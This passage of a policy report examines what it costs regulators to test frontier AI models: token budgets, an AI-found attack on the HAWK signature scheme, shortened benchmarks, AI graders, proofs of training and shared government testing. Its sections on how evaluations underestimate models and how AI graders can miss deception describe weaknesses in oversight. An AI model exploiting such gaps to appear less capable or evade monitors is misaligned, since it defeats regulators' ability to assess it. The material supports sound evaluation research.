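| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics figure is very uncertain because it rests on only 12 problems. On HealthBench, a budget 625 times larger barely improved performance. On AISI's hacking tasks, by contrast, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. If so, a small budget is more misleading in a hacking test than in a test of medical advice. The study included no tests of biological weapons, so it is hard to say how misleading a small budget would be there.

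### The HAWK attack

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way of proving who sent a message. It was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. In 2026, Mythos Preview and one Anthropic researcher found a serious weakness in it. This took about 60 hours and $100,000 in model fees. For the smallest version of HAWK, their attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to break, but would need keys twice as long to be as secure as intended.

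A routine test would almost certainly have missed this. The $100,000 spent on this single question is nearly 1,200 times the $85 that AISI paid for one run of The Last Ones on Claude Opus. It is also about two-thirds of the cost of running every benchmark eight times in the previous section's example bill.

Anthropic had several copies of the model work together. One copy dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but another made it work. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that the attack extends well-known tools and needs no fundamentally new mathematics. The model may therefore have succeeded largely because it could keep trying and checking ideas for days, which a short test doesn't allow.

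A regulator still could not count on finding a flaw of this size for $100,000. Anthropic chose to publish its strongest results, and its searches found only slightly better attacks on some other schemes, including the SHA-1 hash function, so the average cost per major discovery is presumably higher. A lucky run might also have found the HAWK attack for much less.

### What a deadline rules out

More money lets a tester run many attempts at once, but some of the work has to happen in order. The tester runs the model, reads the logs, fixes the setup and tries again. If a run takes 60 hours and reading the logs takes two days, only one full round fits into a week, and six fit into the month of early access requested in the June executive order.

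Even a developer that knows its own model well may need more than a month to explain a test score. OpenAI published its explanation of the ARC-AGI-3 scores on July 29, twenty days after the date ARC Prize lists for GPT-5.6, but its previous model, GPT-5.5, had already scored a suspicious 0.4% on the same benchmark.

Checking a surprising success takes time too. Mythos Preview took a week to develop its attack on weakened AES, and two Anthropic researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was correct. They were not cryptographers, and specialists might have been faster. Even so, a government tester who got such a result halfway through a one-month window would probably have had to report it as unconfirmed. The HAWK attack was much easier to check, because running the program shows whether it recovers the key.

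Starting earlier is only a partial solution, because the model keeps changing. AISI received two versions of Mythos Preview. It used the earlier one for its initial evaluation, and the later one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. An early test gives the tester more time, but with a model that may be less capable than the one customers eventually get.

Even well-funded testers leave some questions unanswered. AISI acknowledged that its March study had enough runs to show that larger budgets raise success rates, but too few to estimate those rates precisely. AISI also could not determine exactly how much of the improvement came from the models rather than the scaffold.

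### When more spending doesn't help

The most expensive test is not necessarily the best one. The $1,577 run on Online Mind2Web scored two points lower than the $171 one. Hugging Face adds that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most runs on the Princeton leaderboard. On the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning in a run that cost almost $50,000, and 62.7% with maximum reasoning at about half the cost.

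Splitting a budget over more attempts has mixed effects. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten short attempts instead of one long one, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. On FrontierMath, the share rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newer models did worse.

AISI and Irregular suggest measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the token limit is very low, because hardly any attempts succeed. It falls as the limit rises, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that were already failing. The lowest cost per success is a good guide to what a sensible attacker would pay for an attack. But the token limit that produces it is a poor choice for testing whether the model can do something at all,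 because a few successes may come only with much larger budgets.

Tests can also overstate the danger. McFadyen and colleagues give a model credit if any of its answers is correct, even when the model could not identify which one. On HealthBench, models sometimes reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A patient who could not grade the answers might well have followed the last one.

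A test with unlimited elicitation can similarly assume an unrealistic user, one with a fine-tuned model, $100,000 to spend and an automatic marker for every attempt. A government hacking unit could have all of these and a lone amateur has none, so the right level of effort depends on whom the rule is meant to guard against.

It also depends on how long the model will be available. If the price of reaching a given score keeps falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, an attack that costs $100,000 today will cost between $1,000 and $4,000 in two years. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can add safeguards as attacks get cheaper, but one that has published the weights cannot take them back.

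### How much effort could a rule require?

A legislator could require developers to spend a minimum amount on testing. Inspectors could check the spending from invoices, but the minimum would soon be out of date, and a developer could meet it by running a bad scaffold for a long time.

A better minimum would be to test the model with the tools and settings that paying customers get. This would have exposed the ARC-AGI-3 gap, and an inspector could check it cheaply by comparing two configuration files. The test would still miss what determined outsiders can do. Faisal reports that ARC Prize's two 2026 competitions drew 98,208 entries from 8,466 teams, and only four passed 85% on the older ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. A single testing team is unlikely to match the best of the thousands who will experiment with a model after release.

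Another option is to make the tester keep raising the token budget until the score stops improving. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" along these lines. McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast a score is still rising at the limit B with

g = [y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2

where y is the score in percentage points. The numerator is the gain from the last doubling of the budget, and dividing by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.30) converts it into the gain from a tenfold increase. They treat growth as weak if g is below 1.

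That works as a description but would be fragile as a legal test. AISI's hacking set has 355 attempts, so one success adds 0.28 percentage points to the score. A single success in the second half of the budget gives g = 0.94, and two give 1.87. One lucky run could therefore decide whether a developer complies. A regulator would need many more attempts or a looser threshold. Also, a flat curve shows only that the setup tested has reached its limit. A model whose scaffold keeps deleting its memory may level off at a low score however many tokens it gets.

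The most workable standard would probably have the developer start from its customers' settings, then raise the budget until the score levels off or the cost exceeds what the relevant attacker could afford. The EU's requirement for state-of-the-art evaluation might already support something like this. Regulators could build on a structured protocol for elicitation experiments from July 2025, which AISI lists on its *Science of Evaluations* page.

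Whatever the standard, a report should state the effort behind each result. AISI did this well when it estimated that, in its own setup and with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble the tasks in AISI's test set. A fuller statement would also give the model version, the tools and scaffold, the number of attempts, any feedback or fine-tuning, and how many days the testers had.

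A safety report should also state how many failures happened because the budget ran out. When McFadyen and colleagues told models whether their answers were right, about 39% of failed runs on TerminalBench ran out of budget, compared with about 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. Counting these unfinished runs as evidence that the model lacks an ability is misleading. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* at one time marked unfinished tasks as incorrect and left out any system that cost $10,000 or more to run. Those rules may suit a public ranking, but in a safety report they would give a model a low score because the tester ran short of money.

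Disclosure of this kind would make enforcement cheaper. An official who doubts a developer's low score would otherwise have to rerun the test, and a rerun with a weaker setup would probably produce another low score. If the developer has to state its token limit and settings, the official can check that statement against the logs without running the model.

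## How much cheaper can testing and verification become?

A tester can save money by running fewer tests, by reserving the expensive ones for models that a cheap test has flagged, or by giving some of the work to AI systems. For a few kinds of claim, a technical record or proof could replace a test.

### Asking fewer questions

Many benchmark questions reveal little about a particular model. If almost every model answers a question correctly, one more correct answer is hardly news. Item response theory, which comes from human testing, puts a number on this. It gives the probability that a model answers a question correctly as

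P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. If a = 2 and b = 1, a model with θ = 2 succeeds 88% of the time and one with θ = 4 succeeds 99.8% of the time.

A question's information is a²P(1 − P), which is greatest when P is 50%. In this example, the information is 1 for a model with θ = 1 and about 0.01 for a model with θ = 4. A tester would need about 100 such questions to get as much information about the stronger model as one question provides about the weaker one.

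To use the theory, testers first collect answers from many existing models and estimate a and b for each question. They can then give a new model an adaptive test, in which a program repeatedly picks the most informative question for its current estimate of θ and updates the estimate after each answer. In *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), 50 questions out of 37,682 were enough for a reliable estimate.

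The method also works on safety benchmarks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted the formula to eight of them, using answers from up to 192 models. On several benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen questions gave a good estimate of the full score, cutting the cost by 97–99%. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) studied six benchmarks, including one on biology knowledge relevant to weapons. The savings were at least 80% wherever the method could reproduce the ranking closely enough, and 99.9% in the best case.

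These percentages are impressive, but the tests were already cheap. OR-Bench-Hard, one of the benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues shortened, has 1,318 questions, so at two cents a question the whole test costs about $26. The saving would be worthwhile if a specialist had to mark the answers. At five minutes an answer and $150 an hour, marking all 1,318 would cost about $16,500, and marking ten would cost $125.

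Coarse-to-fine testing also saves money, by testing weaker models on fewer examples. *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023) presents a version for Stanford's HELM tests called Flash-HELM. It first estimates a model's rank from 20 examples. If the model is clearly outside the top group, testing stops. Otherwise the tester moves on to 50 examples, then 200, then 1,000, then the full set. This cut computing by a factor of 100 to 200 in many cases, with only small changes in rank. But it saves less on the best models, which go through to the larger samples and are the ones a regulator of frontier AI is mostly interested in.

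Agent benchmarks have fewer tasks to drop. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* tests the simple rule of running only the tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents solved. This removes 44–70% of the tasks, which Hugging Face describes as a 2- to 3.5-fold saving. For a typical agent, it saves about $447 of the roughly $800 cost of running the benchmarks.

In newer results, the saving depends heavily on the benchmark. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, looked for the smallest set of tasks that preserved the agents' ranking. On the OSWorld benchmark, 50 of 295 tasks were enough, almost a sixfold reduction. On OSWorld2, 52 of 63 tasks were needed.

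Shortening a benchmark also requires first running the full version on several agents. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* puts the minimum at five to ten agents, and closer to fifteen for stable results. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) describes a method that shortens ordinary benchmarks well using full results from only five models.

Tests that involve training a model can hardly be made cheaper. Assessing one new model design on The Well, a collection of 16 scientific datasets, takes 80 training runs of 12 hours each and costs about $2,400. Leaving out some of the datasets lowers the cost, but the tester then doesn't learn how the design performs on them.

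### Rankings and legal thresholds

Most of these methods aim to rank models correctly, but a legal rule usually depends on a model's absolute performance, such as whether it can do something dangerous or fails less often than some limit.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* found that short tests predict agents' rankings better than their actual scores. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the correlation between predicted and true rankings stayed between 0.90 and 0.96, where 1 would be perfect. The short tests explained 90% of the variation in actual scores under the easiest conditions, but 65% for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold and 54% when the researcher split the agents at random. The paper recommends against using the method to support claims about absolute capability.

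Short tests are especially inaccurate for frontier models. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) built short tests from the results of weaker models and then used them on the strongest 30%. The typical error of their best method rose from 1.9 to 11.4. A random sample of the same number of questions had an error of 3.8, which a correction designed for this situation reduced only to 3.6. A regulator testing a new frontier model will often face the same problem, because the older models used to build the short test are weaker. Even under normal conditions, the method tended to underestimate the best models, which is more dangerous in a safety test than overestimating them.

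Random sampling is therefore a sensible default for an enforcer, but it saves less. If a model would answer 60% of all the questions correctly, its score on a random sample of 100 will be within about 10 percentage points of that figure 95% of the time. Getting within 5 points takes 400 questions.

The two purposes also conflict over which questions to drop. Tasks that no agent can solve add only noise to a ranking, but they may be the most important ones for enforcing a rule about dangerous abilities, because the first model to solve one could be the model the rule is meant to catch. Similarly, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed questions on which all models behaved alike, since these cannot distinguish between models. A regulator would still want to know if a new model agreed to a request that every earlier model had refused.

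Tests for rare failures can't use fewer trials without weakening the result. If a model shows no failures in n trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Cutting the trials from 30,000 to 300 therefore raises that bound from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

When a regulator only needs to rank models, running some tasks from each of several benchmarks works better than running every task in one. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimates that about 14 tasks from each of nine benchmarks would rank models reasonably well for $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. Adding more tasks of the same kind may help very little. On Online Mind2Web, even unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153, because the ranking depends so much on the scaffold. A tester who saves money on tasks could usefully spend some of it on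 testing with a second scaffold.

### Screening before the expensive test

In staged testing, every model takes a cheap test, and only the models it flags take an expensive one. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) suggests how a regulator might do this for hacking. Developers would start with HonestCyberEval, which is easier than a real attack because it gives the model strong guidance. They would run costlier tests, such as BountyBench or CyberGym, only if there were signs of higher risk. Developers have similar arrangements. For example, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* combines automated evaluations, which can keep up with frequent model updates, with expert-led "deep dives".

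However, a screen can miss a dangerous model, which then never gets the full check. Suppose an agency has to check 200 model versions in a year, including updates, and ten have a dangerous ability. The full check costs $364,000, as in the example bill, and catches 90% of the dangerous versions. The ordinary screen costs $5,000 and also catches 90%, but it wrongly flags 20% of the harmless versions. A more cautious screen at the same price catches 99% of the dangerous versions but wrongly flags 60% of the harmless ones.

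| | Full check for all | Ordinary screen first | Cautious screen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full checks needed | 200 | 47 | 124 |
| Total cost | $72.8 million | $18.1 million | $46.1 million |
| Dangerous versions caught, on average | 9.0 | 8.1 | 8.9 |

The ordinary screen costs 75% less than giving every version the full check, but it misses 0.9 more dangerous versions on average. The full check therefore costs about $61 million for each extra dangerous version it catches. That would be worth paying if a missed version had more than a 6% chance of causing a $1 billion disaster. The cautious screen saves only 37% but catches nearly as many dangerous versions as the full check.

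The table assumes that the two tests make their mistakes independently. If they tend to miss the same models, the screen does less harm than the table shows, because the full check would have missed those models anyway.

A more serious worry is that 90% may be far too optimistic for a cheap screen. GPT-5.6 Sol scored misleadingly low on ARC-AGI-3, so a screen for that kind of reasoning would have wrongly cleared it. A screen should save money by making the task easier, as HonestCyberEval does, rather than by giving the model less time or fewer tools. A model that fails with generous help will probably fail without it, but the tester learns much less from a failure on a small budget.

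### AI systems as testers and graders

Labour is the largest item in the example bill, so AI systems that do evaluators' work could save more money than shortening benchmarks would. They can already help write test scenarios, play users and mark the results. Anthropic's Bloom, an open-source tool from December 2025, does all three for a behaviour the tester describes. When Anthropic compared Bloom's scores with human scores on 40 transcripts, the rank correlation was 0.86 for the best grading model and 0.75 for the runner-up.

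A correlation of 0.86 is good, but again it measures only how closely the grader's ranking of transcripts matches the human ranking. A grader that rated every transcript two points too leniently would have a perfect rank correlation with the human scores and would still pass models that a human would fail.

PaperBench (Starace et al.) compared its automated marker with human experts on individual pass-or-fail criteria. The marker's F1 score, which combines the share of its passes that were right with the share of true passes that it found, was 0.83 out of 1. That may be accurate enough for comparing research agents, but a developer facing a fine could easily challenge it in court.

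Better marking can also be expensive. According to Hugging Face, using o1 instead of the smaller o3-mini would raise the cost of marking one PaperBench paper from $66 to about $830, more than twice the cost of the attempt itself.

A regulator can correct for an automated grader's errors by having people grade a sample of the same transcripts. The method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) takes the automated grader's average over all the transcripts and adds the average difference between the human and machine grades in the sample.

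Suppose an AI grader reads 10,000 transcripts and finds violations in 5.0% of them. People then grade 400 of the transcripts, chosen at random, and find that the AI missed violations in three and wrongly flagged one. The correction is (3 − 1)/400, or 0.5 percentage points, so the estimate becomes 5.5%. Its standard error, a measure of the likely sampling error, is about 0.54 points. Without the AI grader, people would have to grade about 1,750 transcripts to get an equally precise estimate. If people take 15 minutes to grade each transcript and cost $150 an hour, using the AI grader reduces the cost of human grading from about $65,600 to $15,000.

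The saving disappears if the grader is worse. If it disagreed with people on 5% of transcripts, the standard error would be about 1.1 points, the same as from the 400 human grades alone. The grader is not much use unless its error rate is well below the violation rate, which is hard to achieve when violations are rare. *Prediction-Powered Inference* gives an example from outside AI testing, an analysis of deforestation in which the combined method, using a poor model, needed 40 human labels to reach a conclusion that took 35 without the model.

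Testers often add a second AI grader to check the first. *Agentic Security* (2026) works through the arithmetic for AI systems that search for security flaws. The first grader catches 90% of real flaws and wrongly flags 30% of harmless cases. The second, which sees only what the first flagged, catches 85% and wrongly flags 10%. If 5% of cases are real flaws, adding the second grader raises the share of flagged cases that are real from 14% to 57%, which saves human reviewers a lot of time. But the two graders together miss 23.5% of real flaws, compared with 10% for the first alone.

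This arithmetic also depends on the graders making independent mistakes. *Agentic Security* warns that two prompts to the same model amount to one detector with extra delay. The same problem arises when the grader is closely related to the model being tested. If both learned the same wrong fact about a laboratory procedure, the tested model will give a wrong answer and the grader will mark it correct. If both treat some kind of deception as harmless, neither will flag it. Using a grader from another developer should help, although different developers' models may share training data and tendencies. The human sample is the better protection, as long as the people grading it don't see the AI's grade first.

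*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) proposes that simulated users test deployed systems continuously and that human experts investigate whatever those users flag. The simulated users would include children and older adults, whom a small team of adult testers would probably represent badly. This is another form of staged testing, so the experts would never see a problem that the simulated users failed to trigger.

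### A cheaper version of the example bill

The table below applies these savings to the $364,000 bill. It assumes that a shorter set of tasks cuts the cost of the agent benchmarks to a third, that AI systems do half the staff's work, and that the tester switches to PaperBench Code-Dev. This variant costs less, at about $4,200 a pass, because it marks the agent's code without running it.

| Item | Original cost | Cheaper version |
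|---|---|---|
| Five agent benchmarks, eight passes | $80,000 | $27,000 |
| PaperBench, eight passes | $76,000 | $34,000 |
| Staff | $208,000 | $104,000 |
| Total | $364,000 | $165,000 |

The cheaper version costs 45% as much and is a worse test. The agent results would be better evidence for a ranking than for a claim about a threshold, and the PaperBench results would no longer show whether the code works. Only the saving on staff might leave the test about as good, if people keep checking a sample. The assumption that staff costs would halve is a guess, and AI systems may soon do more than half of this work. The extra cost of ruling out a rare failure stays the same unless tokens get cheaper.

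### Records and proofs

Some legal duties concern what a developer did, such as which tests it ran or how much computing power it used. Technical methods could make it easier to check a developer's claims about these things without repeating the work.

Tamper-evident records are the simplest method. A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different string. A developer could send the regulator a hash of its test logs on the day of the test and keep the logs private. If an investigator later demanded the logs, a matching hash would prove that nobody had altered them since, though not that they were accurate or complete when the developer made them. Computing a hash costs almost nothing, and developers could start doing it now.

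A regulator may also want to know whether customers are using the model that evaluators tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked this by comparing a service's answers with stored answers from the model it claimed to offer. With 500 questions per service, they correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. At two cents a question, the check costs about $10. The check can show that two models behave alike but not that they are identical, and the researchers did not try it on a model trained to evade it.

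Adding up the computing power used to train a model could show whether a law applies to it. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a processor can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and the developer uses 40% of that capacity. Reaching the threshold then takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ processor-seconds, or 100,000 processors running for 29 days. A project of that size leaves purchase records, electricity bills and usage logs, and an auditor could compare them with the developer's figure at little extra cost. It is harder to attribute the operations to a particular model, because a data centre also runs experiments and serves customers, and a developer could split one training run across several sites or describe part of it as something else. The total also doesn't show whether the model is dangerous.

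Proof of training goes further and aims to show that a model came from particular data and a particular training process. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the data it used between them. A verifier picks a few intervals, repeats the training and checks whether the result matches the next copy. On Denain and Wu's estimates, OpenAI spent about $500 million on the final training of released models in 2024, so repeating 1% of it would have cost around $5 million. If the developer had cheated in one interval out of a hundred, repeating one chosen at random would have had only a 1% chance of catching it. The verifier also needs the training data and similar hardware. Even then, large training runs don't repeat exactly because of rounding, so the verifier has to accept near matches, which leaves some room for cheating.

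A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that a calculation produced a certain result without revealing the private data behind it. For example, a developer could prove that a specific model gave certain answers to a regulator's questions while keeping the weights secret. In 2024, a research system called zkLLM took just under 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Even if each trial needed only one such proof, 30,000 trials would take up to 7,500 hours. Frontier models are much larger and agents make many passes per task, so proofs would have to become enormously faster for routine use in agent tests. Such a proof also cannot show that the questions were good or that the developer used a sensible scaffold.

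Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues define four levels of audit assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). At the highest, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. They judged in January that the top two levels were not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and recommended research and pilot projects to make them so. For now, even a well-funded auditor has to take some of the company's evidence on trust.

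## Can governments save by sharing testing tools?

Institutions that test the same model can also save money by not duplicating work. To find out whether a model can break into a computer network, a tester needs a simulated network (the environment), a scaffold, code that scores the attempts, and baseline runs by other models for comparison. If a safety institute, an auditor and a university each produce all four, they pay for the same work three times. Hugging Face gives the example of a developer that runs a set of benchmarks, an academic group that repeats some of them, an auditor that pays to run them again on the model versions it cares about, and a journalist who spot-checks the scores. Most testers publish only a final score, so later testers can't reuse the model's individual answers.

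Some repeat testing is worth paying for because a second run can expose a mistake in the first, but a fifth run of the same code on the same model adds much less.

### Inspect

Britain's AISI released its testing software, Inspect, as open source in May 2024. UK AISI's *Inspect* divides an evaluation into three main parts. The dataset lists the questions or tasks, each with a correct answer or marking guidance. The solver gets the model to respond, using anything from a single prompt to a full agent scaffold. The scorer marks the response by comparing text or by having a model grade it. If the tested model writes and runs code, a sandbox keeps that code away from the tester's real systems. Inspect also saves a log of every run.

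The documentation includes a small test of whether a model can keep track of what people believe. One question asks where Hannah will look for a sweater that she moved from a bucket to a pantry. The solver prompts the model to reason step by step, answer, and then criticise its own answer. The scorer uses a model to mark the result. A tester can run the test on another developer's model by changing one setting in the command.

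UK AISI now counts more than 200 ready-made evaluations for Inspect. Many belong to the Inspect Evals library. According to *Inspect Evals*, a funding appeal on Manifund, the library's users include AISI, METR, the research organisation RAND and CAISI. The appeal sought $50,000 to keep the library going, about a seventh of the example bill for checking one model. Volunteers have done part of the work. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository*, describe organising them into five-week groups to add benchmarks.

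Since May 8, 2026, the Inspect Evals library has accepted new evaluations only as links to versions their authors host elsewhere, because the maintainers could not keep up quality in a single package, according to its *About the Register* page. A regulator that picks one of these newer evaluations therefore has to do more of its own quality control.

### What governments learned from testing together

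The governments' testing network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In late 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network has published three joint exercises.

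| Exercise | Models tested | Tests | Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, a benchmark in 14 languages | US, UK, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Harmful requests in ten languages, hacking | Singapore, Japan, UK |
| July 2025 | Unnamed models acting as agents | Fraud and leaks of private data in nine languages, hacking | Singapore, UK |

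In the first exercise, three teams gave the same model the same school mathematics problems and got scores of 89.9%, 94.8% and 96.4%. They compared code and logs and traced the gap to how their programs extracted the model's answers and how many tokens they allowed for reasoning (Singapore AISI, *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2% after the correction.

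The reading scores also differed: Britain got 73.3%, Singapore 77.5% and the United States 82.7%. No bug caused this difference, but the American team had spent more time on its instructions to the model. If a law had set a threshold of 80%, the model would have been above it only in the American test.

For the second exercise, the members agreed on the hacking prompts in advance and used Inspect to run the tests and read the logs. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this sped up the review. The members also produced 6,000 translated prompts and had people check the automated grader in each language, who found errors in several, especially those with little training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. Sharing probably helped most with this check, since few institutes could have staffed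 it alone.

The third exercise was the largest, with about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools for the fraud and privacy tests. Of the two models tested as agents, one behaved safely in at most 57% of tasks in any language, and the other in at most 35%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the two grading models disagreed with human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases, usually because the models were too lenient.

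In the hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the EU first ran the same baseline, then each changed different settings. They reused code that CAISI had written for one of the benchmarks, although the United States did not take part. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the testers removed the agents' tool for running Python, success rates fell only slightly, but on one benchmark token use rose about 13-fold for one model and 120-fold for the other. Two institutes could therefore report similar scores at very different costs.

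Shared settings also go out of date. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes in July 2025, but AISI later found that newer models were still improving at 50 million. An institute that copied the old limit would now underestimate the newer models.

The three exercises studied testing methods, mostly on models whose weights anyone can download. None tried to establish whether a developer had broken a rule. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the network's work in November and found no later published exercise.

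### Reusing results

Every Eval Ever is a common format and public database for test results (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026). The record for each run lists who ran the test, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings they used and how they calculated the score. An optional second file holds the individual questions and answers, including an agent's full sequence of actions. Converters turn logs from Inspect and two other common tools into this format. By May 2026, the database held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate that repeating the runs would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

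A test score is hard to reuse without the settings that produced it. Testers have reported both 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B on the same knowledge benchmark because they used different testing software. The database keeps both scores and shows where they came from. But it can record only what testers disclose, and 98% of its entries do not identify the service or system that ran the model. A regulator could not rely on most of these results without asking for more information.

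Even official summaries can contain errors. Seah and colleagues found that more randomness in the output worsened the performance of the agent they call Model E but not Model F, while AISI's web summary swaps the two. Anyone reusing the result would be safer working from the logs.

Hugging Face's article, which shares three authors with the *Every Eval Ever* paper, argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shortening tests combined, but it doesn't show a calculation.

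Suppose five institutions each want results from the full Princeton suite with eight repeats, which costs about $320,000. If one runs it, a second replicates it and all five use the results, they pay for two runs instead of five. In general, n institutions that share results and keep one replication save a fraction 1 − 2/n of what they would spend separately. The table compares this with the 2- to 3.5-fold saving from shortening agent benchmarks.

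| Arrangement | Total cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Five full runs | $1,600,000 | None |
| Five shortened runs | $457,000–$800,000 | 50–71% |
| One full run and one full replication | $640,000 | 60% |
| One full run and one shortened replication | $411,000–$480,000 | 70–74% |

Using each result twice would mean paying for half as many runs, or $800,000, which is no better than the weakest shortening method. The article's claim therefore looks too strong for agent benchmarks. It is more plausible for tests that involve training a model, which testers can hardly shorten. Reuse also keeps every task in the test, including the hard ones that matter for a legal threshold.

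Labour reduces the saving. If one person at each institution, costing $300,000 a year, spends two weeks checking the shared logs, the total with a full replication rises to about $698,000 and the saving falls to 56%. These figures are for a suite covering nine models. For one new model, the five institutions would together save about $107,000 in fees, or $2.6 million a year for 24 models.

Sharing the tests themselves can also save a lot. The marking schemes for PaperBench took roughly $115,000 of expert work, so five institutions that each wrote their own would spend about $575,000 in total.

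### Tests that have to stay secret

Publishing a test makes testing cheaper for everyone else but can make the results less reliable. If the questions get into a model's training data, the model may score higher than its ability justifies. In a test of dangerous knowledge, this makes the model look more dangerous than it is. The effect is worse in a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, because a developer could train the model to refuse the published requests and little else.

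The network's guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), suggests keeping a test's questions, answers or both private. CAISI, which the US government recently renamed CAISSI, has done this with DualChem, a set of 600 questions it developed with the company Scale AI about chemistry that has both harmless and dangerous uses. The best models answer about 67% correctly. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026) that governments need their own tests because models learn the widely distributed ones. Scale has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells such tests, but the network's guidance gives the same warning.

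Tests of a model's weapons knowledge pose a further problem because the questions and correct answers could help someone build a weapon. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's safety institute argues for being as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, while withholding chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and hacking datasets and details of successful attacks on safeguards. Inspect suits this compromise because an institute can publish its solver and scorer but keep the dataset private.

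Governments can also share a private test with each other. In the second joint exercise, Britain ran a hacking benchmark that France had developed for internal use, with 13,000 prompts and ten attempts at each. But every additional holder increases the risk of a leak. If each institution had a 2% chance of leaking a test in a given year, the chance that at least one of five would leak it would be almost 10%. Testing a model hosted on the developer's servers also sends the questions to those servers, so the tester has to trust the developer not to keep or train on them.

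It is safer for the institute that owns a secret test to run it and share only the scores. Other governments then depend on that institute's willingness to report. In November, NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026) reported that the American centre had stopped publishing reports.

### Shared mistakes

If every regulator uses the same test, a mistake in it affects them all. Hugging Face notes that an agent that did nothing could pass 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of one customer-service benchmark. In December 2025, the Princeton team removed a scaffold after finding that it leaked test data to the agent. In the third joint exercise, the models ran into faults in the test environment on 13–40% of the hacking tasks they failed, which may have lowered their scores.

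The network found the error in Singapore's mathematics score because three teams had worked separately, using two different testing platforms. When it standardised on Inspect for the next hacking tests, it gained speed but lost some of that protection. The replication in the worked example would be more useful if the second institution wrote its own scoring code, at least for a sample of the tasks. This would cost more than rerunning the first institution's code, but a rerun would mostly repeat any errors in that code.

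Inspect's catalogue, UK AISI's *Evals*, already lists two versions of several benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, so a tester can compare them. Generality Labs, the London non-profit that maintains the Inspect Evals library, asks users who find a faulty evaluation to upload logs that show the problem (*Inspect Evals*, 2026).

The people most likely to notice a mistake may have little control over the test. In the third exercise, the grading models were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's institute wrote new fraud tasks and checked the Kiswahili results, but Singapore ran the models and provided the scoring tools.

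### Can a regulator use someone else's results?

A regulator that wants to fine a developer may need evidence that its own staff can explain and defend. If the regulator relied on a foreign institute's logs, the developer could dispute which model version the institute tested or argue that the settings did not match normal use. NAAIMES points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires evaluations to be reproducible and internally and externally valid, but those standards don't settle what a court would accept from a regulator.

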